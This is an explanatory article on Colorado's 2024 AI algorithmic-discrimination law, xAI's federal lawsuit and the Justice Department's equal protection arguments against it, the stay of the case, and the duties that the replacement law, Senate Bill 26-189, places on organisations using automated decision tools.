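Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first state law challenged in federal court for imposing a duty to prevent disparities in AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it, with reservations, in May 2024, and legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group. The law covered decisions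 about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and government services, and it required organisations using the systems to complete impact assessments. It exempted AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the language model Grok, sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026. Much of xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerns free speech. The company argues that the law would force it to change Grok's answers to match the state's views on race. It also claims that the law violates equal protection because the law itself discriminates without enough justification.

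The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side later that month, with a two-part equal protection claim. One part challenges the duty to prevent unintended disparities. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* describes the department's example of an algorithm whose results are related to ZIP codes or to names more common among minorities. The department argues that a developer would have to make the algorithm more favourable to white Americans to remove the disparity. In hiring or admissions, that change makes it less favourable to other applicants.

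The example assumes that the developer has to adjust the results for one race. If a name or ZIP code has nothing to do with the job, the developer could instead delete it for everyone. Colorado's law also required only reasonable care against *unlawful* effects, so it did not obviously require a developer to eliminate every disparity. The best support for the department's claim is that the law did not explain when an effect was unlawful, so a cautious company might have tried to eliminate every disparity anyway.

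The other part of the claim, which challenges the exemption for diversity, looks stronger. The exemption let a company treat people differently by race for a purpose the state approved of, and the Supreme Court has become very sceptical of such purposes. Colorado could have replied that the exemption applied only to this law, and that Title VII would still have prohibited the same conduct by an employer.

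No judge ruled on these arguments. The company, the department and the attorney general jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, his order protected companies from penalties for violations that occurred up to 14 days after a future ruling on a preliminary injunction.

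Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, and the 2024 law never took effect (Holland & Knight, 2026). The lawsuit was still pending on 8 October (Mills, 2026). The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old law or its replacement. HR Dive (2026) read the 28 days as starting when either new rules or new legislation was adopted, which would have put the deadline in June. The order's wording better fits a deadline that runs from the adoption of rules, and the attorney general had not yet adopted any in early October. A hearing on the rules was scheduled for 26 October, and he must adopt them by 1 January 2027, so xAI's next move could come early that year.

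### What the replacement law requires

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the impact assessments, the diversity exemption and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Instead, it confirms that the state's existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter explain. The changes remove the main targets of both equal protection claims, so xAI would have to rewrite its complaint to pursue them.

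In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the new version. The commission argued that the threat of liability could lead developers to alter their models' outputs in ways that deceive consumers. This resembles the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about pressure on employers, but it relies on consumer protection law, so the commission would not have to show that anyone had discriminated by race.

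The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* focuses on people who have lost something because of an automated decision. An organisation must tell people that it uses an automated decision tool, and within 30 days of an adverse decision it must explain in plain language what role the tool played. The person can ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply defer to the software. These rights could help someone whom a tool has misjudged, but they don't require the organisation to compare groups.

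It is unclear whether these duties apply to public institutions. The new law imposes them on "a person doing business in Colorado", which does not obviously describe a government benefits office. The state's Consumer Protection Act, which contains the law, defines "person" without mentioning government, but the general definition for Colorado statutes includes public agencies. The law also requires human review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

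Other passages suggest that legislators did have public institutions in mind. The law covers decisions about "essential government services and public benefits", including who is eligible. It also lets schools subject to the federal student privacy law use their own procedures, including a "district complaint or appeal process". School districts would have little need for this provision if the law gave them no duties. The attorney general's rules or a court may have to settle the question.

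Even if the law reaches public agencies, it exempts technology used for fraud prevention, so a person wrongly flagged by a tool like Michigan's MiDAS might have no right to an explanation under the law. It also exempts tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, such as the models that shortened care notes in London.

Private contractors have a weaker argument than agencies that the law does not apply to them. A company that runs eligibility checks for a state agency is clearly doing business in Colorado, and may owe applicants notice and human review even if the agency does not. The law also voids any contract clause that would make one party cover liability for another party's discrimination, so a vendor cannot use its contract to make a city pay for discrimination the vendor caused.
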